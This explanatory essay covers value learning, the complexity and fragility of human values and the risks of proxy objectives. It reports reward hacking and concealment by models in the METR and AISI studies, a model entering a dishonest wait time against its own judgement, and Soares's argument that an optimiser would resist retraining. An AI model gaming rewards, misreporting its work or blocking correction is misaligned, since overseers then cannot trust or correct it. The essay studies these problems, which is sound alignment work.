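# How complex human values are, and whether weak AI systems can learn them from people

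## What would it take to give a machine human values?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from data, instead of having programmers write a definition by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to build systems that pursue the goals people intend. In some proposals, a simple machine learns what people value by watching them, and a more powerful one takes the result as its goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an early version in 2001. Whether this kind of approach could work depends largely on how complex human values are and how much of them a limited machine can learn.

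*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate how machines go wrong without malice or malfunction. This section uses a similar example, a household robot whose owner wants it to keep the kitchen clean.

### Writing the goal by hand

A programmer who writes the robot's goal directly needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the robot then tries to make as high as possible. Let the number be minus the count of dirty things in the kitchen. The robot also needs a world model, an internal picture of how the kitchen works, so that it can predict where each plan would lead. With both in place, choosing a plan is arithmetic. For each plan *a* the robot computes

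expected utility of *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the world model, that plan *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

Suppose ten plates are dirty. If the robot washes them, it has a 90% chance of cleaning them all and a 10% chance of missing five, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. If it drops all ten in the bin outside, it is certain to have no dirty plates left, which scores 0, so it bins them.

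The world model made no mistake here. It correctly predicted that the plates would be gone. The utility function simply has no term for still owning plates, and a better world model would not add one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, puts the general point in terms of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought": an agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs about the world do not. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of very capable AI.)

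The programmer can subtract points for discarded plates. Amodei and colleagues consider this kind of fix for a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. A penalty for breaking the vase is easy to add, but the robot might damage a great many other things in the room, and listing them all may not be feasible.

Many machines have no explicit utility function and learn from reward, the signal that reinforces a system's behaviour during training. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, list the usual parts of such a learner: a policy, which is its way of behaving at a given time; the reward signal; a model of the environment; and a "value function", which estimates how good a situation is for the learner in the long run and has nothing to do with human values. The reward has to come from something that a person or a sensor can check easily and often. A cleaning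 robot's owner will not inspect the cupboards after every wipe, so the robot might get its reward whenever its camera sees no dirt. The absence of visible dirt is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning, but also by covering the mess or switching off its camera.

### Learning the goal from examples

Hardly anyone could write down a reliable test for whether a video contains a cat, yet engineers routinely train systems that recognise cats. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks whether systems could learn values in the same way. In the kitchen example, the owner might take two hundred photographs over several months and label each one "clean" or "not clean". The robot would use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, until its labels matched the owner's. The robot's goal would then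 be to produce kitchens that the classifier labels "clean".

Soares points out that a value learner has to sort outcomes, whereas a cat recogniser sorts images. The outcomes are states of the world that the robot predicts its plans would produce, and they include states that nobody has seen or photographed.

Many different rules can also fit the same examples. Suppose the owner usually took the "clean" pictures in the morning and the others after dinner, and the set includes no exceptions. The rule "there is daylight in the picture" then fits every label, as do "no dirt is visible" and "the owner would be happy to cook here". Since the photographs fit all three rules, which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. This might be a preference for simple rules, or something about the network's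 construction that makes brightness easier to pick up than dirt.

Soares retells an old machine learning parable in which a team trains a classifier to spot tanks hidden among trees. It does very well, even on pictures the team held back for testing, but does badly on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all those without came from a sunny one, so the classifier had learned to tell dark from bright. The held-back pictures came from the same two days, so testing on them could not reveal the flaw. The story is not a documented experiment, but classifiers can fail in this way.

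Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it encounters later, exposed the tank classifier's flaw. If the kitchen robot's owner moves to a flat with a windowless kitchen, the robot will scrub without stopping, and the owner will notice by the first evening. But Amodei and colleagues worry particularly about silent failures.

Gabriel and Ghazavi describe these two routes with terms from the machine-ethics writers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A top-down approach starts from a stated principle, and a bottom-up approach learns from behaviour or feedback. One bottom-up method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent pursues from what it does. With a bottom-up approach, the programmer doesn't have to state the right principle in advance, but it is harder to find out what the machine has learned.

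### Representing, reporting and acting

"The robot has learned what its owner values" could mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Suppose a pot of stew on the counter is either spoiled or has been left to cool. The robot represents this distinction, which matters to the owner, if its internal states differ between the two cases. It reports the distinction if it reliably answers correctly when the owner asks whether to throw the stew out. It acts on the distinction if it leaves the stew alone when it is cooling. A robot can do one of these and fail at the next.

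A medical experiment shows that a model can represent information without reporting it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a small language model 400 patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 to be hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%) in its answers. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The probe ranked a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so the 53-point "gap" the paper gets by subtracting them has no very clear meaning. The probe had also learned from the doctors' labels, which the model did not have when it answered. Still, the model plainly contained information about the hazards that often didn't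 reach its answers.

Such a failure can have a mundane cause and need not mean that the machine has hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a preprint from September 2026, describes a very small model that answered "yes" to every question and so scored exactly 50%. How strongly it leaned towards "yes" still indicated the correct answer, but the threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

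Language models also sometimes choose an option they have judged wrong. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test in which models face the same dilemma twice, once as an observer who says which option is right and once as the person who must choose. In one scenario, a hospital administrator has to record an average emergency-room wait of thirty-eight minutes, knowing that a figure below thirty would bring in a bonus that funds her job. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest entry as the right one. In the administrator's role, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one time in five it chose the option it had judged wrong.

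The gap may arise partly because the model had less chance to reason before acting. It wrote out its reasoning before it judged, but had to choose an action by giving a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgements. Training also seems to matter. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each further trained the same Llama 3.1 base model, and only Meta's version showed a detectable gap. The one-in-five figure should not be generalised far, because it comes from a single-author preprint on small models choosing from fixed sets of options. The comparison between the two Llama versions is more useful, since it suggests that whether a model acts on its own judgement depends on how developers train it after it has learned most of what it will represent.

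Larger systems show similar behaviour outside fixed menus. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes models that cheated on programming tasks and, when asked, acknowledged that the user would not have wanted this. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models did not reliably admit to breaking the rules when questioned.

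Soares argued in 2015 that understanding an intention does not compel a system to act on it. He gave the example that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet use contraceptives without qualms.

### Which values?

People do not always act on the values they state, which complicates learning values from them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios, and found only a modest match for both humans and language models. If a robot's owner says that a tidy kitchen matters a great deal but leaves the pans unwashed for three days, the robot has conflicting evidence about what the owner values.

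Even if words and deeds agreed, "human values" could mean either the judgements people make now or the judgements they would endorse with more knowledge and reflection. An owner who doesn't know that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas when mixed might tell the robot to scrub the sink with both. The owner would approve if the robot obeyed, but after learning about the gas would think it had done something dreadful. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be, so far as those wishes agree. His simplest case is a man who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B.

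The bleach is an easy case because the owner would agree at once. It is much less clear what anyone would think about animals or inheritance after fifty years of reflection, and two people might well reach different conclusions. Labelled photographs record only people's present judgements, so a machine that reproduced them perfectly would have learned what people value now, but possibly not what they would value after reflection. Researchers often don't say which of these they mean by "human values". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a substitute.

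### The problem of order

Developers install values while a system is weak, and the system acts on them when it is strong. "Weak" here means much less capable than the system that will act on the values, so a language model that writes working software still counts as weak if its job is to teach values to a far more capable system. The weak and strong systems may be two separate machines, as in Hibbard's proposal, or one machine at two stages of its development.

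Suppose training has given the kitchen robot the goal "no dirt in view of the camera". In its first year, the only ways it can find to clear the view are wiping surfaces and loading the dishwasher, so the kitchen gets clean and the owner concludes that the training worked. A later version can make much more elaborate plans, and it discovers that the kitchen stays spotless if the family cannot get in. The goal has not changed, but the owner's evidence all came from a period when the robot was too limited for the difference between its goal and the owner's to show. The robot's own growth has caused a distribution shift. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of an AI that learns from examples of smiling people. Early on it makes people smile and the method seems to work, but once it is capable enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

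Soares explains why developers might not be able to wait and correct a machine's values later, when it can understand them better. A system that picks the plan with the highest rating uses its current ratings. If it predicts that more training would change those ratings, and so lead to outcomes that it currently rates lower, it will give a high rating to a plan that blocks the training. Researchers call the property of not resisting correction corrigibility, and in 2015 Soares knew of no complete proposal for building it in. Amodei and colleagues list another possible defence, which is to train the reward function in advance and freeze it so that the system has no chance to influence it, but they note that the system then can't go on learning the reward.

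As a machine grows, its learned values can also stop referring to what they were meant to. Soares imagines programmers who train a machine to make diamond and define diamond for it in terms of carbon atoms. The machine later adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its world model no longer contains anything labelled "carbon atom", so its goal may no longer refer to anything, even though the world has as much diamond as before. A person would see immediately that the programmers had meant a nucleus with six protons. Soares suggested that a machine might re-attach its old labels each time its world model improved, but thought this would need new ideas before anyone could state it precisely, let alone use it.

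## How complex are human values?

The complexity thesis is the claim that human values have no short description. If they had one, programmers could write it into a machine and check it line by line. Supporters state the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of information that mathematicians developed in the 1960s.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

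K(*x*) = min { length of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* }

Here U is a fixed computer that can run any program, and *p* ranges over all the programs for it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But Schmidhuber (2008) points out in *Driven by Compression Progress* that there is no general way to find the shortest program for given data. So although a short program proves that data is simple, we can't conclude that data is complex just because we haven't found one.

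To apply this to values, let V be a rule that sorts outcomes as people would. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky asks how much information an AI's utility function would need for the AI to act acceptably without consulting people any further. He thinks it would need a great deal. The description needn't be perfect, but an AI acting on it would have to achieve enough of the possible value. The description must also be usable. A machine with only a hundred internal states might, in principle, find human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. This would count as a short description because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but it would take absurd amounts of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way.

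The thesis also allows for a short program that learns values from people. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky recommended that designers rely on detailed learning from human values. Complexity is therefore a reason to try value learning, and an objection to it only if the learner can't learn enough about those values.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If intelligent machines automatically had good values, designers would not need to describe them. He divides the complexity thesis into parts. Values are intrinsically complex if they consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. They are incompressible if every attempt to replace those facts with an elegant principle fails. He adds fragility, the claim that a small error in the description can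 destroy most of the value, though values could be complex without being fragile.

### The case for complexity

The philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* lists nearly forty things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The length of the list would be little evidence that human values are complex if most of the entries were only means to a few others, as freedom might be if people want it because it makes them happy.

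Yudkowsky replies that such reductions tend to work only when they aren't pursued very far. A system whose only goal is happiness, and which can change little, might well give people more freedom. A much more powerful one would find something that produces far more happiness, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and would no longer need freedom as a means. Some reductions do explain a lot. An older version of LessWrong's *complexity of value* wiki page gives the example of the desire to survive, which explains innumerable human choices, though not all of them.

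The individual entries are also complex. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still give the right intuition. The example somewhat assumes its conclusion, since he decides what the AI fails to infer.

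Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), uses a mindless device instead of an AI. The "Outcome Pump" resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner gives it a photograph of the mother and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Even a wish that kept her alive wouldn't settle whether she could be burned or traumatised, or whether the family dog or a convicted murderer could die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. A finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but he sees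 no reason to think it would be short.

The disaster happens partly because the owner asks for the greatest possible distance. Suppose the owner had asked only for the mother to be a hundred metres away within twenty minutes, and that an ordinary rescue had a one in ten chance of happening and a suitable explosion one in a million. If the pump picked among the successful futures in proportion to how likely they already were, it would produce about 100,000 rescues for every explosion. A crude description of what someone wants can be good enough when the system acting on it stays close to what would normally happen, but the missing details matter more as the system optimises harder.

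In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story because people were citing it as a prediction that very capable machines would fail to understand human values. He denies having claimed this. He writes that the story is about how much a machine's goals must include, not what the machine can predict.

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) is Yudkowsky's account of how human values became complex. Natural selection favours genes only for leaving more copies of themselves. An animal's brain can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, so evolution produced brains that find fat rewarding. The same happened with sex, status, the care of children and much else, so a single criterion gave rise to many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they pursued these rewards rather than more descendants,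 which explains the use of contraceptives in Soares's example.

This history makes it unsurprising that people want many things. It is less informative about how much text it would take to describe those wants, because a fairly compact mechanism could produce a long list of drives. The simplicity of natural selection doesn't show that the description would be short either, because evolution's results also depended on billions of years of accidents. A program that reproduced those results would need a record of the accidents that mattered.

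Yudkowsky also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for their ability to answer questions such as where to find fruit or who was plotting against them, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. An AI that gets many factual questions right may likewise pick up a method that works on new ones. If values have no such core, an AI trained to behave well on problems A, B and C may still behave badly on D.

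The comparison is slightly lopsided. Facts about the world are also enormously complex, and only the method of learning them is simple. That method should be compared with a method of learning values, which might also be simple. But observation corrects a system's false beliefs whether or not it wants correction. Nothing corrects its mistaken values in the same way unless it already treats people's judgements as evidence about what it should want.

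### Counting descriptions

Yudkowsky offers a mathematical reason to expect the search for a simple principle to fail, which is that most strings don't compress. Consider all strings of 1,000 bytes. A byte is eight bits, so there are 2^8000 of them. A description of at most 990 bytes has at most 7,920 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1

Each description produces at most one string, so the fraction of 1,000-byte strings that can be compressed to 990 bytes or less is below 2^7921 / 2^8000, or 1 in 2^79, which is about 1 in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky's figure of fewer than 1 in 1,024 is true but far too high. It is roughly the fraction that can be compressed by ten bits instead of ten bytes.

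The argument would apply to human values if someone had picked them at random from all possible strings, but the things people care to describe are rarely random. Ordinary compression software shrinks English prose to about a third of its size, and physicists have compressed many observations into short laws. Stipulating that the 1,000 bytes are already the shortest description of human values assumes the conclusion.

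A weaker version of the counting argument is that simple value systems are a tiny minority of all possible ones, so anyone who thinks human values are simple needs evidence. This assumes that every string has equal weight. Many theories of inference instead give more weight to strings with shorter programs, which gives each simple hypothesis an initial advantage. The two sides disagree partly about which assumption suits values, so the counting argument adds little. The long record of failed attempts to reduce values to one principle is better evidence that they are complex.

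### Could values be simple after all?

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test this and other single-principle theories by imagining an all-powerful genie that enforces a moral theory literally across the universe. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience for ever. A genie told to minimise suffering would painlessly kill everyone. If it had to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Most readers dislike all these worlds, which suggests that none of the principles captures what they value. Muehlhauser and Helm accept that they can't show this for every moral theory.

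A committed hedonist may accept the universe of tiny, blissful minds and reply that human intuitions are unreliable at that scale. The thought experiment can't refute this. It shows only that hedonism poorly describes what most people now want, which is enough for the complexity thesis if "human values" means people's present judgements.

Even if a theory with only one value, such as pleasure, were true, it might need a long description. A programmer would have to define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe neuroscience in which pleasure is a "gloss" that particular brain regions add to a sensation. But if any reward signal counts as pleasure, a program that stores a very large number might qualify. The programmer would also need rules for whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise total or average pleasure, and how to compare infinite worlds. Utilitarians have argued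 over such questions for decades without producing a formula that could go into a machine. Still, these details might fit in a few pages, far less than a full account of Frankena's list would need.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a different candidate for a simple principle. In his theory, an observer finds something beautiful when it takes few bits to encode, given what the observer already knows, and interesting while the observer is still learning to encode it better:

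I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

where B is the subjective beauty of the data D at time *t* and I is how interesting the data are. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn from it, and so is a screen of white noise, because there is nothing in it to learn. Schmidhuber applies the idea to science, art, music and jokes.

Yudkowsky cites Schmidhuber's account of curiosity as a failed attempt to reduce all human value to compression. But Schmidhuber claimed less in his 2008 paper. He excluded pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, and he wrote that many thinking systems have goals besides curiosity. At a conference in 2009, he reportedly proposed progress in compression as the best goal for an AI. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that such an AI could make more progress by building a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of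 digits and then reveals the key. A billion encrypted zeros look random until the key arrives, after which a few hundred bits describe them all. The AI could repeat this indefinitely without making any art. The example doesn't refute Schmidhuber's account of curiosity, but it shows that a rule can explain much of what people enjoy and still be a terrible goal for a powerful optimiser.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI and ethics for many years, accepts that people's apparent values are complex, but suggests that much of this complexity may be mere behaviour that they would discard after enough reflection. He gives boredom as an example. People get bored, and many would dislike a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over. When Dai asks himself why he would want to keep boredom, he finds an aversion to things that are too easy. He suspects that this comes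 from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which doesn't seem to him a good basis for shaping the future.

Some of the complexity in human values clearly isn't worth preserving. Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which the smell of the room changed people's moral judgements, and hardly anyone would want an AI to preserve such quirks, though researchers have since struggled to reproduce some effects of this kind. They also suggest that people's values might be simpler after reflection, and easier to specify. The evolutionary account can't rule this out, because it explains the motives people have, not the ones they would endorse on reflection.

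One reply to Dai is that some complex values tend to survive reflection because they influence it. A parent who reflects on loving a particular child is unlikely to decide to stop, because that love shapes the parent's judgment. People who begin with a taste for simple principles may end up with simple values, while others keep most of the values they started with. If so, human values after reflection have no single level of complexity. The thesis remains well supported for present values, but Dai's doubts leave it open for values after reflection. A programmer who suspects that the right answer is simple, but doesn't know what it is, still can't put it into a machine.

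### What the genome can hold

The size of the human genome limits how complex the genetic part of human values can be. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Whatever people value purely because of their genes must come from at most 775 megabytes of information, together with the chemistry that turns DNA into a body. The amount that shapes values must be far smaller, because the same DNA also builds livers and bones, and much of it is repetitive.

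The limit set by the genome's size doesn't apply to what people learn. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain can store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a person takes in as many bits in about 17 hours as the genome holds. Most of that input has nothing to do with values, so the figure doesn't measure how complex learned values are. But it means the genome's size can't show that the values of an adult, who has had a language, a family and perhaps a religion, fit into 775 megabytes.

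In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explain values mainly as a product of learning. They propose that the genome supplies fairly simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and a brain that learns most of what it knows after birth. When a child happens to drink juice and the sugar triggers a reward, the brain strengthens whatever led to the drinking. Over time this produces a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations similar to those that were rewarded. In their account, a person's values are a large collection of shards, which bargain with one another and come to cover things the reward circuits cannot detect, such as the welfare of a friend abroad.

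The word "shard" recalls Yudkowsky's "shards of desire", but shard theory attributes most of the complexity of human values to experience. It holds that evolution supplies a short list of rewards, whereas *Thou Art Godshatter* holds that evolution supplies a great many separate desires. If shard theory is right, a developer might be able to reproduce the process that creates human values without writing the values down.

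That would require the right experience as well as the right rewards. Two children with nearly identical reward circuits can grow up to hold very different values, and a machine with no body or childhood could differ from both much more. The innate part may not be simple either. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, so evolution can build in some fairly specific interests, although a crude detector of two dark spots above a third might be enough for this one. Shard theory is a plausible hypothesis about where values come from, but nobody has yet tested it well enough in people to say how much of the complexity of values is learned rather than specified in the genome.

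### Short descriptions for a well-informed reader

Frankena's list is only about 600 characters long because its readers already know what friendship and justice are. The best-known empirical list, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, is short for the same reason. He and his colleagues asked people in dozens of countries to rate how important different values were as guiding principles in their lives, then mapped which ratings tended to go together. They found ten broad types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The types relate to one another in similar ways in most countries. For instance, people who care a lot about stimulation tend to care less about security and conformity. People in most countries also rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

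These surveys are good evidence that human values have a shared structure. But if each of the ten types gets a score from one to six, a person's profile contains only about 26 bits. Two people with the same profile can disagree about abortion, or about whether to save the dog. The method also detects differences in what people rate as important, so it might miss a value that everybody takes for granted, such as there being conscious people in the future. The ten types summarise how people's priorities vary, but readers have to know already what "benevolence" means.

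Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional version that captures this dependence. K(V | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can also consult W, which here is a good model of the world, including people and their language. Up to small correction terms,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V | W)

so V can be very complex on its own and still need only a short description once W is available. Schmidhuber gives an example with faces. A system that has seen many faces can store a typical one, and then needs to record only how each new face differs from it.

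Suppose a world model already contains a million concepts, including everything on Frankena's list. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, so pointing to all forty or so entries would take roughly 800 bits, or 100 bytes. Specifying the trade-offs between them would take more, unless the model can already predict how people would make those trade-offs. In that case the description might shrink to something like "what these people would approve of if they understood the outcome". Anyone who says that values are too complex to specify should therefore say whether they mean K(V) or K(V | W). The stories of wishes and genies suggest that K(V) is large, but K(V | W) could still be small.

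Even a short pointer to human values can pick out the wrong concept, because a good model of people contains many concepts close to the intended one, such as what people praise in public or what they would approve of after a clever salesman had talked to them. Separating the intended concept from these may take only a few extra bits, but those bits have to be correct. The concepts in a learned model also don't come with labels, and the definition of K(V | W) guarantees only that a shortest program exists, not that anyone can find it. Even if K(V | W) is small, a machine won't necessarily adopt V as its goal.

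K(V | W) also depends on whose model W is. A capable system may already have a concept of consent, in which case a brief instruction or a few examples are enough to identify it. A simple machine that recognises faces and voices has no such concept, so its teachers would have to supply much of the missing knowledge along with the values. The description is therefore longest for the kind of weak learner that some proposals rely on.

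## How much is lost if a description of values is slightly wrong?

The fragility of human values, meaning how much would be lost if a description of them were slightly wrong, is a separate question from their complexity. For example, a phone number is short, but one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger, while a much longer shopping list is still useful with one item missing.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit both human morals and what he calls metamorals, reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

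### One missing value

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored. It finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third mind lacks only the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

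He claims that more than one human value is so important that losing it would ruin everything, but not that all of them are. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three, and adds that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few. He would also welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. His view therefore allows for enormous differences in most of what people value, but very little error in a few values.

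Yudkowsky later illustrated the claim with numbers. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI that has 950 of them might create 0% of the value rather than 95%, because the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious. He uses these invented figures to explain why it is so dangerous when several rules fit the same labelled examples. Every happy person in a set of photographs is conscious, so a machine can't learn from the photographs to distinguish being happy from merely behaving happily.

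Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a machine to value variety, because most goals call for only a limited amount of exploration. Someone who has just moved to a city and wants good dinners should try many restaurants, because a good find improves every later meal. Once they are unlikely to find anything better, the efficient policy is to go back to the best restaurant every night. A critic could answer that new information helps with almost any goal, so a powerful machine might keep exploring for a very long time. Even then, it would stop when exploring no longer helped it reach its goal, and it would have no reason to want variety in anyone else's life.

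None of this explains why a value that a machine lacks should disappear from the world. A machine that doesn't care about variety might leave people's varied lives alone. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, added the premise that a universe even fairly good for people needs resources, and that machines pursuing most other goals would use those resources differently.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

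Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this competition for resources into a mathematical model. They describe a state of the world, *s*, by L numbers called attributes, each of which measures something a person wants more of. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility U(*s*) goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
- Only states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. The function C also goes up with every attribute, so having more of one thing leaves less room for the others.
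- Each attribute *k* has a minimum, b_k.
- A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes and goes up with each of them. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state *s*\*, then every attribute *k* that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, so *s*\*_k = b_k. Suppose the robot has stopped while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. It could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so this state can't be final.

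Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises and then falls. By simple arithmetic, the highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. Users may be worse off than when the system started, but true utility is still 71% of its maximum.

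An invented example shows when the loss is total. Suppose a robot divides thirty units of resources among goods *a*, *b* and *c*, and its proxy ignores *c*. If the proxy is *a* × *b* or √*a* + √*b*, the robot will choose 15, 15 and 0. The table compares this division with others under two assumptions about what people value.

| Division (*a*, *b*, *c*) | *a* × *b* × *c* | Share of best | √*a* + √*b* + √*c* | Share of best |
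|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 9.49 | 100% |
| 12, 12, 6 | 864 | 86% | 9.38 | 99% |
| 14, 14, 2 | 392 | 39% | 8.90 | 94% |
| 15, 15, 0 | 0 | 0% | 7.75 | 82% |

If the values of different goods multiply together, losing one good makes the others worthless, but if they add, the others keep their value. Yudkowsky's consciousness example is multiplicative, since discoveries and friendships may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. Adventure and a good reputation, two entries on Frankena's list, look more additive, because a life without adventure can still be good. Human values probably combine in both ways, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that only some losses would be fatal.

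The loss also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose value is multiplicative and the proxy includes *c* but gives it half the proper weight, so that the robot maximises *a* × *b* × √*c*. It then chooses 12, 12 and 6, which preserves 86% of the value. If the proxy omits *c* altogether, the robot chooses zero for *c* and all the value is lost.

However, additive values can be unsafe when *c* can fall below zero, which it could not do in the examples so far. Suppose *c* measures how clean the air is, with negative numbers for pollution, and true value is √*a* + √*b* + *c*. The robot could raise *a* and *b* to 65 each by lowering *c* to −100. That would bring true value down to about −84, and the robot could keep lowering *c*.

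The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which the loss can be this bad. For each level of utility *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds exactly when, for every proxy of this kind and every *u*, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to *u* or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. A high enough minimum for the omitted attributes limits the damage. If a law guaranteed at least five units of *c* in the multiplicative example, the robot would choose 12.5, 12.5 and 5, and 78% of the value would survive.

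The paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers found the proofs sound, but one pointed out that much depends on the assumption that more is always better, so the robot always gains from having more of what its proxy counts. A robot that gained nothing beyond twelve units each of *a* and *b* would stop there and leave six for *c*.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete proxy can still be useful if people keep updating it. Suppose true value is *a* × *b* × *c*, and the three quantities start at 2, 2 and 26, for a value of 104. An extra unit of *a* would add 52, while an extra unit of *c* would add only 4, so a proxy that ignores *c* is a good instruction at this point. As a robot moves resources from *c* evenly to *a* and *b*, true value rises to 1,000 when all three reach 10. If people don't update the proxy then, the robot keeps taking resources from *c* until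 true value falls to zero.

They call the benefit an attribute gives per unit of resources its sensitivity. If the proxy includes the attributes that are currently most sensitive, small changes that improve the proxy also improve the person's life. The person has to update the proxy or switch off the robot before the world changes so much that this stops being true. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and to leave them able to change its goal. The robot must also not waste resources. If it could wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible gain, it might do enormous harm however briefly it ran, so the best guarantee would come from switching it off immediately.

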